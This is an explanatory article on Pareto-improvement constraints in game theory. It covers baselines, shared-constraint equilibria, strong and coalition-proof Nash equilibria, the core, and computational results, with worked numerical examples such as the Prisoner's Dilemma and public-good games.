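# Pareto-improvement constraints in games: joint actions that leave no participant worse off

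## What it means to leave no participant worse off

In economics and game theory, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). A group can require that its joint actions leave no member worse off. For example, two firms might sign a contract, or a hundred countries might sign a treaty, only if each party ends up with at least as much as it would have had without the deal. This requirement is a Pareto-improvement constraint, or Pareto constraint for short.

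A joint action that leaves no participant worse off is appealing, but it may not last. Someone who gains from an agreement may gain more by breaking it, and a few participants may gain by breaking it together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when that happens.

### The baseline and the constraint

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number representing how much the player values the result. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) builds a version from prison sentences. Police question two suspects. If neither confesses, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. A suspect's payoff is 11 minus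 the years in prison. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 10, 10 | 1, 11 |
| Player 1 defects | 11, 1 | 6, 6 |

If the other suspect cooperates, a suspect gets 11 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If the other defects, the suspect gets 6 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so both suspects defect and each gets 6. This pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

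The baseline, or default, is the outcome if the players agree on nothing, together with its payoff to each player. Here it is mutual defection, with payoffs (6,6). Mutual cooperation gives both players more, so it is a Pareto improvement on the baseline, and it is the only one in the table. It is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that from there nobody can gain without somebody losing. The outcomes (11,1) and (1,11) are Pareto-efficient too, but they are not Pareto improvements, because each leaves one player five points worse off than the baseline.

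To state the constraint exactly, let a joint action *a* specify one action for every player, let u_i(a) be player i's payoff from it, and let b_i be player i's baseline payoff. The Pareto constraint admits the set

P(b) = { a : u_i(a) ≥ b_i for every player i }.

The baseline belongs to this set, so a group can satisfy the constraint by doing nothing. Terminology varies slightly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, call an outcome a weak Pareto improvement if u_i(a) ≥ b_i for all players, and a strict one if at least one player also gets more than the baseline. "Pareto improvement" below means the strict kind.

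The test does not measure how good an outcome is for the group as a whole. Suppose the baseline is (2,2) and the options are (3,3) and (9,1). The second option has the larger total, 10 against 6, but the constraint excludes it because Player 2 would drop from 2 to 1. If payoffs are in money and Player 1 can pay Player 2, a payment of 3 turns (9,1) into (6,4), which satisfies the constraint and which both players prefer to (3,3).

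Adding up players' payoffs is meaningful only if one player's points are worth the same as another's. The constraint has the advantage of not needing that assumption, because it compares each player's payoff with that same player's baseline. Multiplying all of Player 1's payoffs by three, baseline included, therefore doesn't change which joint actions satisfy the constraint.

The constraint needs a baseline that the players agree on, and they may not agree on one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each can dare or swerve. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, both drivers get −9 if they crash and 3 if they both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If the baseline is the crash, every other outcome is an improvement for both drivers. If the baseline is (5,1), only (5,1) itself leaves neither driver worse off, and the same is true of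 (1,5). If each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5, and no outcome gives both of them that. Even a fair coin toss between (5,1) and (1,5), worth 3 to each on average, looks like a loss to both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that asking the drivers what they expect doesn't settle the baseline, since a driver who claims to expect the equilibrium that is better for them is also making a threat.

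### On average, or every time

When a joint action has a random result, as with the coin toss, "no worse off" can mean no worse off in expectation (on average, with each possible result weighted by its probability) or no worse off whatever the result.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a joint action can satisfy the constraint in expectation and still leave one suspect worse off. Suppose the suspects toss a fair coin to decide which of them confesses and which stays silent. Each has an even chance of 11 and of 1, which averages to the baseline of 6. Yet one of them is certain to serve ten years, against five with no agreement. Mixing in some cooperation raises the average but doesn't remove the risk. If they cooperate half the time and toss the coin the other half, each expects 8 but still has one chance in four of ending up with 1.

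Which version is right depends on what the payoffs measure and when the players can back out. If the payoffs already reflect how each player feels about risk, a player should judge the agreement before the toss by its average payoff. After the toss, the loser would rather have had no agreement, and if the loser can still back out, an agreement that was fine on average may fail.

### A filter, a rule on moves, or a guarantee

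People also use the same inequality, u_i(a) ≥ b_i, for quite different purposes, and much of what a proof establishes depends on which purpose its author had in mind.

As a filter, the constraint limits what the group may propose or choose at the outset. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025), for example, a set of agents looks for the joint action with the highest weighted total payoff that gives each agent at least a minimum payoff. The agents try actions at random, and each broadcasts a single bit signalling whether it is satisfied. Each agent then settles on the action that most often coincided with everyone being satisfied. Because the agents share the aim of raising the weighted total, none of them has a motive to switch later. The two suspects do have a motive, because after they agree on (10,10), which passes the filter, each can collect 11 by confessing.

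A rule on moves also applies the inequality to everything a player does afterwards. It prohibits a suspect from confessing after both have agreed to stay silent, because confessing would lower the other's payoff from 10 to 1, below the baseline of 6. Mutual cooperation becomes stable because neither suspect can defect.

The remaining use is as a guarantee under uncertainty. Nobody knows how the players would have played without the agreement, and the group wants a change that leaves everyone at least as well off whatever they would have done, without assigning probabilities to the possible defaults. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) posed this problem for players who act through representatives. Even improving every cell of the payoff table can leave the players worse off. Suppose the drivers in Chicken fit stronger bumpers, so that each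 loses 2 in a crash instead of 9, and nothing else changes. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each dares one time in six before the change and expects a payoff of about 2.67. Afterwards, each dares two times in five and expects 2.2. No entry in the table got worse, but both drivers are worse off because they dare more often when crashes are less harmful. A guarantee of this kind therefore needs an assumption about how people will play the changed game.

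### Three people and a common pot

A small public-good game shows what a rule on moves can and cannot achieve. Three players start with 10 units each. Each player either keeps all 10 or contributes all 10 to a common pot, and every player receives r for each unit in the pot, whether or not they contributed. In the baseline, nobody contributes and everyone has 10.

When r is below 1, a player who contributes 10 gets back only 10r from that contribution, so each player always does better by keeping the 10. Without a rule, nobody contributes. But if r is above one third, all three do better when everyone contributes than when nobody does. The table gives the payoffs to a contributor and to a keeper for two values of r.

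| Number contributing | r = 0.4: contributor | r = 0.4: keeper | r = 0.5: contributor | r = 0.5: keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | – | 15 | – |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 10 |

Now impose the rule that no player may make a move that leaves anybody below 10. At r = 0.4, full contribution gives everyone 12. A lone defector would get 18 and push the other two from 12 to 8. The rule prohibits it, no player has any other move to consider, and full contribution is an equilibrium. (It also stops two players who defect together, since they would leave the third with 4; in general, resisting groups takes a stronger property, strong Nash equilibrium.)

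At r = 0.5 the pot is more productive and the rule fails. Full contribution gives everyone 15. If one player defects, that player gets 20 and the other two fall to 10, which is the baseline. They lose a third of their payoff, but the rule allows the defection because they are no worse off than with no agreement. The rule blocks a second defection, which would leave the last contributor with 5. Two players therefore contribute for no gain, and the third takes the whole benefit.

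The rule protects only the baseline, so whoever defects first can take what the group has gained above it. This problem grows with the size of the group. With n players, full contribution beats the baseline when r exceeds 1/n, but a lone defection breaks the rule only when r is below 1/(n−1). Both conditions hold between 0.33 and 0.5 for three players, but only between 0.1 and about 0.11 for ten. Ten players at r = 0.4 could have 40 each, but the rule lets players keep dropping out until three contributors remain with 12 each, while the seven who dropped out have 22 each. In a large group, each defection does a little harm to many people, and the rule allows that harm as long as nobody falls below the baseline.

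The group at r = 0.5 could again rule out the lone defection by raising the floor and prohibiting any move that leaves somebody below 11. But 11 is a target, no longer what the players would have had without an agreement, and they would have to agree on it too.

### When one player's options depend on the others

In an ordinary game, each player has a fixed set of actions. Under a rule on moves, the actions a player may take depend on what everyone else is doing. For example, at r = 0.4 a player may keep the 10 if the other two keep theirs, but not if they contribute theirs. Game theorists call these generalized games, and say that players have a shared constraint when a single set of permitted joint actions applies to them all.

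The notion of equilibrium adapts easily to a rule that permits only some joint actions. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) defines a generalized Nash equilibrium for finite games as a permitted joint action from which no player has a permitted and profitable move. The paper illustrates a related concept with two drivers at a crossing with traffic lights. If the rule requires each driver to go on green and wait on red, obeying the lights is an equilibrium because neither driver has another permitted choice. If the rule is only that the drivers must never both go or both wait, there is a second equilibrium, in which each driver goes on red and waits on green.

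Boufous and colleagues also prove that tightening a constraint never destroys an equilibrium that still satisfies it. Their proof covers finite games in which the players can coordinate on a random signal, but the same reasoning applies more generally, because a tighter constraint only removes possible deviations. So if the baseline is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, it remains an equilibrium under the Pareto constraint. This guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it also means the rule gives no player a reason to leave the baseline. At r = 0.4, for example, it is an equilibrium under the rule for all three players to contribute, but also for all three to keep their money.

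If the baseline isn't itself an equilibrium, a theorem is needed to show that an equilibrium exists. Gérard Debreu introduced games with such constraints in 1952 and proved that an equilibrium exists, provided that every player always has some permitted move whatever the others do. Later work on shared constraints builds on Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965). It proves that a game with shared constraints has at least one equilibrium if the set of permitted joint actions is closed, bounded and convex (any point on a straight line between two permitted points is also permitted), and each player's payoff is continuous and concave in that player's own action. Concavity rules out increasing returns.

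Requiring the permitted set of joint actions to be convex excludes some games. Suppose the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma choose probabilities of cooperating, and neither may expect a payoff below 6. Mutual defection is permitted, and so is Player 1 always cooperating while Player 2 cooperates five times in nine. Halfway between the two, Player 1 expects only about 5.4, so the permitted set isn't convex. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, prove that an equilibrium exists without assuming convexity. They require each constraint to be concave in each player's own action taken separately. They also require that, at any point on the boundary, every player can loosen all the binding constraints at once by changing their own action. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails this second condition at mutual defection, where any change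 by Player 1 helps one suspect at the other's expense. The constrained game has an equilibrium anyway, because the baseline, mutual defection, is one.

The public-good game meets Rosen's conditions once players can contribute any amount from 0 to 10. At r = 0.4, full contribution gives each player 12. From there, the constraint rules out keeping all 10 but allows a player to cut their contribution to 5. The pot then holds 25 and pays everyone 10, so the other two get exactly the baseline and the player who cut back gets 15. Full contribution was stable before only because players had to contribute all or nothing. In every equilibrium of the divisible game, two players contribute some amount t and get exactly 10, while the third contributes t/2 and takes all the gain. This holds for any t from 0 to 10, and any of the three can be the one who contributes less.

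### Which equilibrium, and at whose expense

A continuum like this is typical. In *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026) stress that choosing one equilibrium from the many decides how the players share the burden of the constraint. Their running example is electric cars charging from a limited supply. Engineers usually pick the "variational" equilibrium, in which every player faces the same implicit price for the shared resource, and many defend this choice as fair. Hall and colleagues show that this defence holds only if the players' costs are in comparable units. Tripling one car's cost function leaves the set of equilibria unchanged but can change which of them is variational, and that change is justified only if the factor of three measures a real need. In the divisible public-good game, where contributing costs each player the same 0.6 per unit,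 the equal-price convention perversely selects the equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

The equilibria may also be inefficient. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) studies games in which players claim portions of a resource of fixed capacity. Across all games of this class, the efficiency of both generalized Nash and variational equilibria ranges from none to full.

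### Adopting one another's limits

All this takes the shared constraint as given. In the working paper *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, Braouezec and Kiani (2021) ask where it might come from. They start with individual constraints, where each player respects only their own limit, which may depend on what the others do. They then let K be the set of joint actions at which every player's limit holds, and suppose that all players agree to stay inside K, so that each player now respects the others' limits too. They call this an endogenous shared constraint.

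A Pareto constraint fits the scheme exactly. The individual constraint "I must not fall below my own baseline" doesn't protect full contribution at r = 0.4, because a defector gets 18 and still satisfies it. Together, the individual constraints generate the shared constraint "Nobody may fall below their baseline", which does protect full contribution.

They prove that every Nash equilibrium under the individual constraints is also one under the shared constraint, but the converse can fail. An equilibrium under individual constraints satisfies everyone's limit, so it also satisfies the shared constraint. The shared constraint gives each player the same options as before or fewer, so a player who had no profitable move still has none. In their counterexample to the converse, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each wants their own number to be as small as possible. Player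 1 must keep the sum at or below 1, and Player 2 must keep it at or above ½. Under individual constraints, the only equilibrium is for Player 1 to choose 0 and Player 2 to choose ½. Under the shared constraint, Player 1 must also keep the sum at or above ½, so every way of splitting the ½ between them is an equilibrium, including (½, 0).

Agreeing to respect another participant's limit can also create an equilibrium where there was none. In the paper's carbon model, each country's profit rises with the fossil energy it burns, and each has a ceiling on the pollution that reaches it, some of it from abroad. Suppose country 1 is affected only by its own emissions and has a ceiling of 10 units, while country 2 is affected by both countries' emissions and has a ceiling of 6. (The paper uses symbols; these figures are for illustration.) Country 1 burns 10. Country 2 is then over its ceiling even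 if it burns nothing, so the game has no equilibrium. If country 1 also accepts country 2's ceiling, Rosen's theorem applies and an equilibrium exists. Any division of the 6 units is an equilibrium, even one that gives them all to country 1, so the agreement doesn't settle how much each country burns.

The paper's public-good application has two contributors, each of whom must also add half of whatever the other gives. Agent 1 has a budget of 4. Agent 2 has no budget but will withdraw if the project is too poor, and would ideally contribute 9 in total. If each agent considers only its own constraints, agent 2 gives so much that the matching requirement alone exceeds agent 1's budget, and no equilibrium exists. If agent 2 respects that budget, there is a continuum of equilibria, and the paper computes one in which agent 1 gives 5/3 and agent 2 gives 14/3.

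Braouezec and Kiani add that all these equilibria are Pareto-efficient, but this is inconsistent with their own numbers. Agent 1's total outlay, including matching, is 4 at each equilibrium, so agent 1 is indifferent among them. Agent 2's total is 5.5 at the equilibrium they compute. If agent 1 gave 1/3 and agent 2 gave 22/3, the result would be another equilibrium and a Pareto improvement, because agent 1 would still be at 4 and agent 2 would be at 7.5, closer to the ideal of 9. The existence result doesn't depend on the efficiency claim, but an equilibrium under a shared constraint can evidently be Pareto-inefficient.

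The theorem also assumes that players stay inside K, which is the hardest condition to secure in practice. Braouezec and Kiani say this takes a binding agreement, which they don't model. They distinguish outside coercion, where a law or regulator can fine violators, from restraint that a group, such as the parties to a treaty, must maintain among themselves with nobody to impose a fine. Boufous and colleagues also set enforcement aside. At r = 0.4, a player can still get 18 instead of 12 by keeping the 10, even when that move is prohibited.

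## Strong Nash equilibrium: when no group gains by deviating

An agreement that nobody enforces lasts only as long as the parties cannot gain by breaking it. Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. When players can talk to each other, this requirement is too weak, because two of them may gain by deviating together even though neither would gain alone.

*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives the example of three pirates with 300 coins to share. Each pirate either cooperates or defects. If exactly two defect, they overpower the third and take 150 each. Otherwise, each pirate gets 100. All three cooperating is a Nash equilibrium because a lone defector gains nothing. But any two pirates can raise their shares from 100 to 150 by defecting together.

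The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced a stricter test in 1959. Take a joint choice s, a coalition S, and some new choices s'_S for its members, while everyone else keeps to s. Then s is a strong Nash equilibrium if no coalition S has new choices such that

u_i(s'_S, s_{−S}) > u_i(s) for every player i in S.

A coalition's deviation counts only if every member strictly gains while the other players keep their strategies fixed. A coalition can consist of one player, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

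The pirates do have a strong equilibrium, in which all three defect and each gets 100. If two of them change their choices while the third keeps defecting, the two never have more than 200 between them, so they can't both gain. Each pirate also gets 100 when all three cooperate, but then the third pirate's action lets the other two gain by deviating together.

### Efficiency, and a common mistake

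A strong equilibrium is always weakly Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other joint choice makes everybody strictly better off. If such a choice existed, the coalition of all players could all gain by switching to it.

In a two-player game, a strong equilibrium is exactly a weakly efficient Nash equilibrium. The only coalitions are Player 1, Player 2 and the pair. The Nash condition rules out profitable deviations by either player alone, and weak efficiency rules out joint deviations that make both players better off.

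In the Prisoner's Dilemma these two requirements conflict. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, but both suspects would raise their payoffs from 6 to 10 if they cooperated. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium, even if the suspects randomize. *Computing Equilibrium Beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that a shared random signal doesn't create one either.

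With three or more players, a Nash equilibrium can be Pareto-efficient without being strong. Gaskó, Lung and Dumitrescu (2014), in *Computing Strong Nash Equilibria for Multiplayer Games*, wrongly assert that any Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium is strong, whatever the number of players. In a small counterexample, Players 1 and 2 each choose A or B, while Player 3 makes no choice but receives a payoff, listed third.

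| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1, 1, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |

When Players 1 and 2 both choose A, neither gains by switching alone. This is also Pareto-efficient, because Player 3 gets 0 in every other outcome. But Players 1 and 2 can double their payoffs by switching to B together. The Nash condition doesn't rule this out because it only covers switches by one player, and Pareto efficiency doesn't because the switch leaves Player 3 worse off.

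The only strong equilibrium here is for Players 1 and 2 to both choose B, which lowers the total payoff from 7 to 4 and leaves Player 3 with nothing. A strong equilibrium therefore need not protect players outside a coalition. The Pareto constraint protects Player 3 if the baseline is (1,1,5), because it forbids the pair from reducing Player 3's payoff from 5 to 0, but it allows the move if the baseline is (0,0,0).

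### Which deviations should count

Strong equilibrium is a demanding standard, and several variants change what counts as a successful deviation.

A strictly strong equilibrium also has to resist deviations in which some members of the deviating group gain and the others are no worse off. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (Braggion, Gatti and colleagues, 2015) calls this a "super strong" equilibrium. Some games have a strong equilibrium but no strictly strong one.

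A k-strong equilibrium only has to resist coalitions of up to k players, on the reasoning that large groups are hard to organize. The cutoff can matter a lot, as in a coordination game that Gaskó and colleagues use as a test case. Each of n players picks an effort level between 0 and 10 and gets the lowest effort anyone picked minus half their own effort. If everyone picks 4, each gets 2. No group of n−1 players can improve on this, because the remaining player keeps the minimum from rising above 4. All n together can move to 10 and get 5 each. Every common effort level is therefore (n−1)-strong, but only 10 is strong. *Coalitional Nash Equilibria* (Laraki, 2014) generalizes the idea by starting from an arbitrary list of coalitions that can form.

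Another variant counts only deviations that the coalition would stick to. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can talk freely but can't make binding agreements. A coalition's plan to deviate then rules out an agreement only if no smaller group within the coalition would abandon the plan for a further deviation that passes the same test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects who plan to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation will each want to defect again, so their plan doesn't count and mutual defection is coalition-proof. In the three-player game, by contrast, the pair's move to B is credible, because a player who went back to A alone would drop from 2 to 0.

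Coalition-proofness is arguably more consistent when nobody can make commitments, because strong equilibrium treats every coalition, including the coalition of everyone, as able to hold its members to a plan. Suspects with that ability could agree to stay silent. But a coalition-proof outcome may be inefficient, as mutual defection is, or may not exist. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) extends the concept to players who share a random signal. It can't guarantee existence in general, but it proves existence for games in which repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions (those that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do) leaves a single outcome.

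If members of a coalition can pay one another, a deviation succeeds whenever it raises their total payoff, because the winners can compensate the losers. An equilibrium that resists all such deviations is "sum-strong". The three-player game has no sum-strong equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 can always secure a total of 4 by choosing B, so they would deviate from any other outcome. But from that outcome, all three players can raise their total to 7 by returning to A, with Player 3 paying the other two.

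### Where strong equilibria exist

The conditions in Rosen's theorem guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but not a strong one. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Each player loses one point per unit of their own number and gains two points per unit of the other player's. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with continuous choices, and it meets Rosen's conditions because its payoffs are linear. In its only Nash equilibrium, both players choose 0 and get 0, although both would get 1 if they both chose 1.

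Nessah and Tian (2009), in *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria*, add a sufficient condition called coalition consistency. It holds if each coalition's member payoffs can be weighted so that, for any starting point, a single joint action maximizes every coalition's weighted total at once, with each coalition taking the outsiders' starting choices as given. A fixed-point argument then produces a joint action that is its own best response for every coalition. No coalition can improve on it for all its members, because that would raise its weighted total.

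Suppose each player's effort x lowers their own payoff by x² and raises the other player's by x. Player 1 must supply at least 1/3 and Player 2 at least 3/4. Acting alone, each supplies the minimum. At these levels, an extra unit of effort lowers Player 1's own payoff by about 2/3, so Player 1 gains only if Player 2 adds more than 2/3 of a unit in return. An extra unit lowers Player 2's own payoff by about 1.5, so Player 2 gains only by adding less than 2/3 of a unit for each unit from Player 1. They can't both gain by doing more, so the minimum efforts are a strong equilibrium. If both minimums were zero, a small exchange of effort would benefit both players, and there would be no strong equilibrium. Nessah and Tian apply their results to an economy with environmental spillovers and to a simple oligopoly.

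Some congestion games also have strong equilibria. In these games, a player's payoff from using a resource, such as a road, depends on how many players use it. If each driver picks one road from a common list, and a road's travel time is the same for everyone on it and never falls as traffic increases, then every Nash equilibrium is strong. Suppose a group of drivers switches roads from such an equilibrium. If some road ends up busier than before, at least one member has moved onto it, and that member can't have gained, since moving there alone wouldn't have helped. If no road ends up busier, each road carries as many cars as before. The members have only traded places, so their total travel time is unchanged and they can't all be faster. When a route combines several roads, this argument fails, and there may be no strong equilibrium.

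Strong equilibria always exist if all players have the same payoff, because no coalition can gain by deviating from the joint action that maximizes it. In *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) study such games as a way to control groups of machines. To measure how bad a k-strong equilibrium can be, they use the k-strong price of anarchy, which is the payoff in the worst k-strong equilibrium divided by the best possible payoff.

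Ferguson and colleagues' main application is to covering problems, where agents choose which resources to cover and a resource counts once however many agents cover it. Suppose agent 1 can cover x or y, each worth 1, while agent 2 can cover x or something worthless. If agent 1 covers x and agent 2 covers the worthless item, the total is 1. Neither agent can improve it alone, but together they can cover both x and y and get 2. The original total is half the optimum, which is also the general bound for covering problems when only single agents can deviate (k = 1). Ferguson and colleagues compute the exact bound for each k with a linear program (an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints). For 20 agents, the bound rises from one half at k = 1 to 1 at k = 20.

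Allowing larger coalitions to deviate can only help here because the players' interests coincide. Any deviation that benefits its members benefits everyone else equally, so the Pareto constraint would never block it. In the three-player game with Player 3 on the sidelines, allowing pairs to deviate did harm instead.

### Repetition and the core

Players who meet repeatedly can punish a deviation later. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, summarizes a theorem he had proved the year before about players who play the same game infinitely many times and each care about their own average payoff. A payoff is "acceptable" if, for every coalition, the outsiders can prevent its members from all getting more. He proved that the acceptable payoffs of the original game are exactly the strong-equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game.

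The set of acceptable payoffs is a version of the core, the set of payoff divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone. Donald Gillies defined the original core, which assumes side payments. Let v(S) be the total that coalition S can secure. A division of the whole group's total is in the core if the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S).

In the three-player game, Players 1 and 2 can together secure 4, and the whole group can reach 7. The core contains every division of the 7 that gives nobody less than 0 and gives Players 1 and 2 together at least 4, such as (2.2, 2.2, 2.6). So an agreement with payments can be stable even though the game has no sum-strong equilibrium, because the payments are now part of the agreement. But if the baseline is (1, 1, 5), the division (2.2, 2.2, 2.6) violates the Pareto constraint, since Player 3 gives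 up 2.4 to keep the other two from leaving.

The core can also be empty. If any two pirates could seize all 300 coins whatever the third did, each pair would demand 300. These demands add up to 900 but count each pirate twice, so meeting them all would take 450 coins. In Geffner and Tennenholtz's game, the third pirate can limit the other two to a combined 200 by also defecting, so the equal split is the only division in the core.

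Game theorists call this version the β-core. It has no side payments, and outsiders can respond to what a coalition does. In the repeated game, everyone follows an agreed sequence of actions, and if a coalition departs from it, the others punish that coalition forever. Anything the coalition gained before the punishment began doesn't affect its average payoff over infinitely many rounds.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has strong equilibria. A suspect whose partner always defects can't average more than 6, and no pattern of play gives both suspects more than 10. The payoff from permanent cooperation, (10,10), is therefore a strong-equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. Some unequal averages are too. If both cooperate in five rounds out of nine and only Player 1 defects in the other four, Player 1 averages about 10.4 and Player 2 averages exactly 6. A pattern that favored Player 1 any more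 would push Player 2 below 6, and Player 2 would do better to defect.

Neyman (2006), in *Aumann Awarded Nobel Prize*, relates this to the better-known folk theorem, which applies the same method to Nash equilibrium. The folk theorem allows any achievable average payoffs that give each player at least what the others can hold that player to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this includes (6,6), so endless mutual defection is an equilibrium too. Letting the two suspects deviate together eliminates the inefficient equilibria and leaves the efficient averages that give both at least 6. These are the same as the efficient outcomes that satisfy the Pareto constraint on average.

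Another of Aumann's examples shows why "on average" matters here. Player 1 can end a round at once, for payoffs (2,1), or let Player 2 choose between (6,0) and (0,6). In a single round Player 2 would choose (0,6), so Player 1 ends it at once. If they repeat the game, Player 2 can alternate between the two options, and both average 3. If Player 2 ever takes the 6 out of turn, Player 1 ends every later round immediately and Player 2 averages 1. The arrangement is stable and leaves both better off on average, but in every round one player gets 0, which is less than either would get if Player 1 ended the round at once.

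The theorem depends heavily on infinite patience and on threats that may hurt the players who carry them out. *Refinements of the β-core and the strong equilibrium and the Aumann proposition* (1988) requires the punishers' strategies to be best responses to the deviation. Under that restriction, each modified strong equilibrium still corresponds to a point in a similarly modified core, but the paper doesn't establish the converse. Some games have no acceptable payoffs. In the three-player game, repetition doesn't help Player 3, who has no action that could punish anyone.

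### Why randomized strong equilibria are rare

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomize, but randomizing almost never helps produce a strong equilibrium. *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2013) gives an example in which two players each have three actions. If both choose their third action, each gets 1. If only one does, both get 0. If neither does, they play a matching game for a prize of 5, which Player 1 wins if their choices match and Player 2 wins if they differ.

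Both players choosing their third action is a Nash equilibrium, and no cell of the table gives both more than 1. But the equilibrium isn't strong, because if each player tosses a coin to choose between their first two actions, each expects 2.5. Checking a candidate against every cell of the table is enough for Nash equilibrium but not for strong equilibrium, because coalitions can also randomize.

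The coin-tossing outcome is a strong equilibrium, but a fragile one. Braggion and colleagues prove that if both players randomize in a strong equilibrium of a two-player game, the payoff pairs they might reach must all lie on a straight line that doesn't slope upwards. Here the pairs are (5,0) and (0,5). Roughly, this is because players who randomize are indifferent among the actions they use, so either can shift probabilities alone without lowering their own payoff. If some pair of shifts helped both players, they would make it. Reversing one player's shift reverses the effect on both payoffs, so no pair of shifts can hurt both either.

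If a single 5 in the table is raised to 5.1, the outcomes no longer lie on a line, so this equilibrium is no longer strong. Braggion and colleagues show that games with a randomized strong equilibrium have measure zero for any number of players, meaning that a game with randomly drawn payoffs has zero probability of having such an equilibrium. This holds even if only coalitions of one or two players can deviate. In the rare games with three or more players that do have one, the strong equilibrium may put positive probability on an outcome that is worse for everyone than some Nash equilibrium.

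### How hard they are to find

With n players there are 2^n − 1 coalitions to check, or more than a million for 20 players. Gatti and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of players, checking a proposed strong equilibrium with rational probabilities takes polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the game's size). Finding one, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete for two players, and no known method does it efficiently for every game.

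Gatti and colleagues extend the NP-completeness claim to any fixed number of players. This looks unsafe, because equilibria of games with three or more players may require irrational probabilities, which their check doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues cite a later result by Berthelsen and Hansen that the three-player problem is complete for the class ∃R, which contains NP and is probably larger. For large networks where each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours, Greco and Scarcello prove in *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (2012) that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is harder, at the second level of a hierarchy in which NP is the first.

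These results describe the worst case. Randomized strong equilibria are so rare that searching the table's cells will usually settle whether a two-player game has a strong equilibrium. Braggion and colleagues use this fact in an algorithm that runs in polynomial expected time after small random changes to the payoffs. Under such changes, finding a strong equilibrium is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium, though in most games the search may quickly show that no strong equilibrium exists.

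### Making the temptation as small as possible

If no joint action resists every coalition, a group can look for the one that comes closest. Liu and colleagues define the minimum average-strong equilibrium for this purpose. It is a probability distribution π over joint actions, from which a shared random device picks what everyone should do. Each coalition S considers ignoring the device and playing some fixed joint action a'_S. Its average gain per member is

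(1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} E_{a∼π}[ u_i(a'_S, a_{−S}) − u_i(a) ].

The equilibrium is the distribution that minimizes the largest such gain over all coalitions and their options. It always exists, because the largest gain varies continuously with π and the set of distributions is closed and bounded, and it can be computed with a linear program.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 10, 11, 1 and 6 is small enough to solve by hand, with three deviations to check. Let p be the probability that both players cooperate, q the probability that only Player 2 defects, and r the probability that only Player 1 defects.

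| Deviation | Average gain per member |
|---|---|
| Player 1 always defects | p + 5q |
| Player 2 always defects | p + 5r |
| Both always cooperate | 4(1 − p) |

More cooperation makes defecting alone more tempting but reduces what the pair can gain by deviating together. One-sided outcomes only add to the temptation, so q and r should be 0. The best compromise sets the two gains equal, p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8. The suspects then cooperate 80% of the time and defect together 20% of the time. Each has an expected payoff of 9.2, and the largest average gain from deviating, alone or together, is 0.8. Neither suspect ever gets less than the baseline of 6.

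That last property depends on the payoffs. In the version of the game that Liu and colleagues use, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other gets 0. The solution now selects each of the two one-sided outcomes half the time, and the largest average gain is 0.1. Each player expects 0.5, well above the baseline of 0.2, but one of them gets 0 in every play. The solution uses one-sided outcomes here because the exploited player would gain only 0.2 by also defecting, compared with 5 in the first version.

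A group that wants to protect everyone every time can add the Pareto constraint to the linear program by excluding the one-sided outcomes. The best remaining distribution is an even split between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each player expects 0.4, and the largest average gain doubles to 0.2.

The method averages gains within a coalition, so unlike the Pareto constraint, it requires payoffs that are comparable between players. If all of Player 1's payoffs in the first version are tripled, the minimum average-strong equilibrium has Player 1 defecting against a cooperating Player 2 about 25% of the time, which leaves Player 2 with 1 instead of the baseline 6. The concept is better suited to groups that can make side payments in a common currency.

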